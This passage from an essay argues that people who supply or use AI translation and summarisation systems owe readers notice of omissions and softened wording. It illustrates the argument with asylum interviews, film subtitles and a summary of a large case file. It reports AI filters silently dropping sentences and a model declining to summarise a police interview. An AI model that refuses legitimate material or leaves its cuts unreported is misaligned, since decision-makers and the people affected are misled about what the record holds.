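The case for these duties can be set out in five premises:

1. The reader cannot check the translation.
2. A change in it can alter a decision.
3. Someone who supplies or uses the system can know of the change.
4. Telling the reader costs less than the harm it is likely to prevent.
5. People whose work others depend on should spare them a serious harm if they can do so at a smaller cost.

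It follows that someone should tell the reader. The last premise is moral, so measuring omission rates could not establish it. It is related to Nord's principle of loyalty but doesn't depend on what readers expect. A supplier who knew that a translation had softened a threat would have a reason to tell the reader, even if everyone had come to expect softening.

The first premise is weaker than it used to be, because anyone with a phone can now put the same text through a second model and compare the results, often for free. This is sensible, but it requires the source, which many readers never receive, and a reason to doubt the first translation. The second model may also make the same changes as the first. If two models each soften 30% of insults independently, both will soften the same one 9% of the time. If similar training has taught them to soften the same insults, the figure could be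 as high as 30%, and the agreement between the translations would wrongly reassure readers. Giving readers the source would weaken the premise further, which is a good reason to do it.

The effort put into disclosing changes should vary with the stakes. Most changes may not matter. Spanish readers lose nothing if a translation drops "in a way", and a note about it would waste their time. But the importance of a change depends on the decision the translation informs, which the system rarely knows about. Lopez Vera gives the example of urgent medical guidance that comes out sounding optional. The translation would be nearly complete, but a patient reading it could reasonably decide to wait. Where an institution knows that a translation will inform a diagnosis or a criminal charge, it should assume that small changes matter.

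The objection to the third premise is more serious, because nobody can report an edit they haven't detected. But limiting the duty to known errors, as most court interpreters' codes do, would reward providers for not looking for errors. A provider that ran no checks would have nothing to disclose, while a careful competitor would have to disclose dozens of doubtful sentences.

The duty to report should therefore include a reasonable search for omissions and changes. An operator can delete sentences from good translations and measure how many of the gaps its checker finds. It can also pay bilingual readers to examine a random sample of real work, which would reveal softened wording that the checker misses. A provider that can't identify which sentence has changed can still report, for example, that two in every hundred Portuguese police statements lost a sentence in its tests. That doesn't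 help the officer find the missing brother, but her force may decide to use an interpreter for serious cases. If a reasonable search wouldn't find an error, nobody has failed in the duty to report it, but the institution still has to decide whether it can accept the uncertainty.

### When telling costs too much

Warnings have a cost even when they are accurate. Let *q* be the chance that a flagged passage contains a change that would alter the decision, *L* the loss from deciding wrongly and *c* the cost of checking the passage. If people act on a share *a* of the warnings they see, the expected gain per warning is

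*a*(*qL* − *c*).

Suppose that 7% of alarms are correct and that one real omission in ten would change the decision. Then *q* is 0.007. If a check costs £2, it is worthwhile when a wrong decision would cost more than about £290. Refusing asylum to someone in danger is far worse than losing £290, so a check is worthwhile there, but not for a lost joke in a film. These numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that a check always finds the problem.

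The formula also shows how alarm fatigue causes harm. An ignored warning does little harm by itself, but people who see many weak warnings start to ignore the strong ones too. If staff act on 80% of serious warnings, and a flood of trivial ones reduces that to 40%, half the benefit is lost. This is a good reason to limit the warnings that readers see, but not to hide deliberate cuts, which a filter can report without guessing. If there are so many cuts that the marks become tiresome, the reader learns how heavily the filter edits, which is important to know.

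Some laws may forbid operators from telling users that something was cut. For instance, a court can ban publication of a name, or a government can require censorship and expect companies to hide it. A ban on the content often still allows the operator to mark the omission, as in "[name withheld by court order]". Alibaba's error message shows that at least one translation service operating under Chinese censorship gave its users some notice. If the law forbids any sign of a cut, the operator can withhold the whole translation, as Bing did, or refuse to offer the service for that kind of text. If the operator does neither, outside auditors have to disclose the cuts, and institutions abroad that need complete translations should buy them from another provider.

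A marked gap could also help someone trying to get round a safeguard. A translation of bomb instructions, for example, should not note that "the step about the detonator" is missing. The mark should reveal nothing about the omitted content, or the system should openly refuse the whole document.

Other readers have asked for a summary, so they have agreed to some omissions and don't want a list of everything left out. But someone who asks for the main findings of a drug trial hasn't agreed to have "worked in the people studied" changed to "works". Readers can also waive notice of omissions only for themselves, so a caseworker who prefers short translations can't waive it for the applicant whose words are left out.

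Another objection is that honest operators may lose customers, because a service that admits to omissions will look worse than one that hides them. This is probably true, and it is the best argument for requiring disclosure by law or in public contracts. If a hospital requires every bidder to report omissions on the same set of documents, bidders can no longer gain an advantage by hiding them.

The fifth premise may ask too much of free services. Someone who translates a menu with a free app has no contract for careful checking, and it would be odd to demand a bilingual reviewer. But free services should at least mark deliberate cuts, since this requires no review and the app's developer already knows that the filter acted. The more expensive duties belong mainly to institutions that rely on such a service when making decisions about other people.

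### An asylum interview

Suppose a woman describes how soldiers searched her house and adds, "They came back the next night." The AI interpreter omits that sentence. Months later, she mentions the second visit in another interview. The caseworker compares the English transcripts, finds a new and apparently convenient detail, and concludes that she made it up.

Under the SAFE-AI procedure, this conversation isn't low-risk and needs a human interpreter. If the authority uses AI anyway, it should tell the woman and her lawyer in advance and give them a real chance to object. A person who fears deportation may not feel free to refuse, so an on-screen notice alone would achieve little.

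Cuts are especially likely to matter in asylum interviews because claims often involve torture, rape or political abuse, which safety filters may block. If a filter removes anything, the interview should stop until an interpreter can supply the missing words. A transcript with a marked gap is not good enough for deciding a claim, but it is much better than a fluent one that makes an attack sound less violent than the applicant described.

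The translator can flag doubtful passages directly to the interviewer, who can ask the woman to repeat herself. A fairly high rate of false alarms is tolerable because repeating an answer takes seconds. But people may suffer if they have to describe an assault repeatedly, so the interviewer might leave some passages for a bilingual reviewer to check against the recording.

The woman is also the best person to notice an omission, because only she knows what she meant to say. The authority should have a human interpreter read the English record back to her in her own language before anyone relies on it. If the same AI system translated it back, it might hide the problem again. She may not notice every gap in a long record, so her lawyer also needs the recording, with each answer in the transcript linked to it. A sentence about the second night could then settle the apparent contradiction in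 a few minutes.

### A film subtitle

A film character says, "For God's sake, Martin, I've told you a thousand times that I'm not going to sell the bloody house", and the subtitle reads, "I'm not selling the house, Martin." The subtitle leaves out much of the sentence because viewers need time to read and to look at the picture. Viewers know that subtitles are condensed, so the omission is mostly permitted, and a note about it on the screen would do more harm than the cut.

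A line in the credits is enough to disclose that AI translated the film. The distributor should still have someone check the subtitles against the soundtrack before release, and can send that person any doubtful lines. Viewers don't need to see confidence scores, such as 70% for the translation of a pun.

Deliberate edits should be disclosed even in entertainment. If the distributor has ordered milder language throughout, the film's description should mention it, as some broadcasters do with edited versions. If the distributor has removed a line about a political leader to satisfy a censor, viewers and the director should be told. Labelling that cut "condensed for reading speed" would be misleading, because the line would have fitted on the screen.

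The original dialogue plays alongside the subtitles, so a bilingual viewer may catch a mistake and complain. A deaf viewer can't compare the subtitles with the voices, and may have no other access to the dialogue. The distributor could offer fuller subtitles as an option.

The answer depends on the film. In a documentary, a witness to a massacre might say, "I think it was the police". Cutting "I think" from the subtitle would save two words but turn a tentative statement into an accusation, so the subtitler should cut something else. A court that later wants to use the interview should order a full translation from the recording and ignore the subtitles.

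### A thousand-page file

The reader of a summary needs to know whether the system processed every part of the file before choosing what to include. The reader doesn't need a complete list of omissions, which for a five-page summary of a thousand-page file would be about as long as the file.

Suppose that a program divides the file into 100 chunks, and that each has an independent 0.5% chance of failing because of a refusal, a bad scan or a technical fault. The chance that at least one chunk fails is

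1 − 0.995<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.39.

Nearly four summaries in ten would then rest on an incomplete file. The reader probably wouldn't notice, because a summary without ten pages of police interviews can read just as well as one with them. Yet the program can easily record which chunks failed, so this is one of the cheapest disclosures to make. A short table at the front would do, such as this invented one for a social worker's file:

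| Pages | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1–410 | Case notes | Processed |
| 411–436 | Handwritten letters | Scan unreadable |
| 437–446 | Police interview | Model declined to summarise |
| 447–1,000 | Medical records | Processed; 38 pages cited |

The social worker can ask a colleague to read 36 pages instead of 1,000. The table doesn't show whether the summary includes the important facts from the other 964. "Processed" means only that the text went through the model, which may have used little of it. The institution should give the system a fixed list of facts that the decision always requires, such as allergies, threats or earlier complaints, and have it report each one as found, with a page number, or not found. A separate search for the items reported as not found would be a useful check.

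Every claim in the summary should have a page link, including claims that something never happened. The links let managers check a surprising sentence quickly, but can't lead them to a fact the summary omits. The person the file is about may be able to spot what is missing. She would know, for example, if the summary described her as managing well but left out two falls. She should therefore see the summary before it affects her care, unless there is a good reason to withhold it.

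European law would require little of this. AI summaries need a machine-readable mark, but the law requires a visible label only on published text about matters of public interest, and a summary in a social worker's file isn't published. A colleague who receives it as an ordinary document might see no sign that AI wrote it. The council would have to require the label, the table and the page links when it buys the system, because a manager with 40 cases and a readable five-page summary is unlikely to ask for them later.
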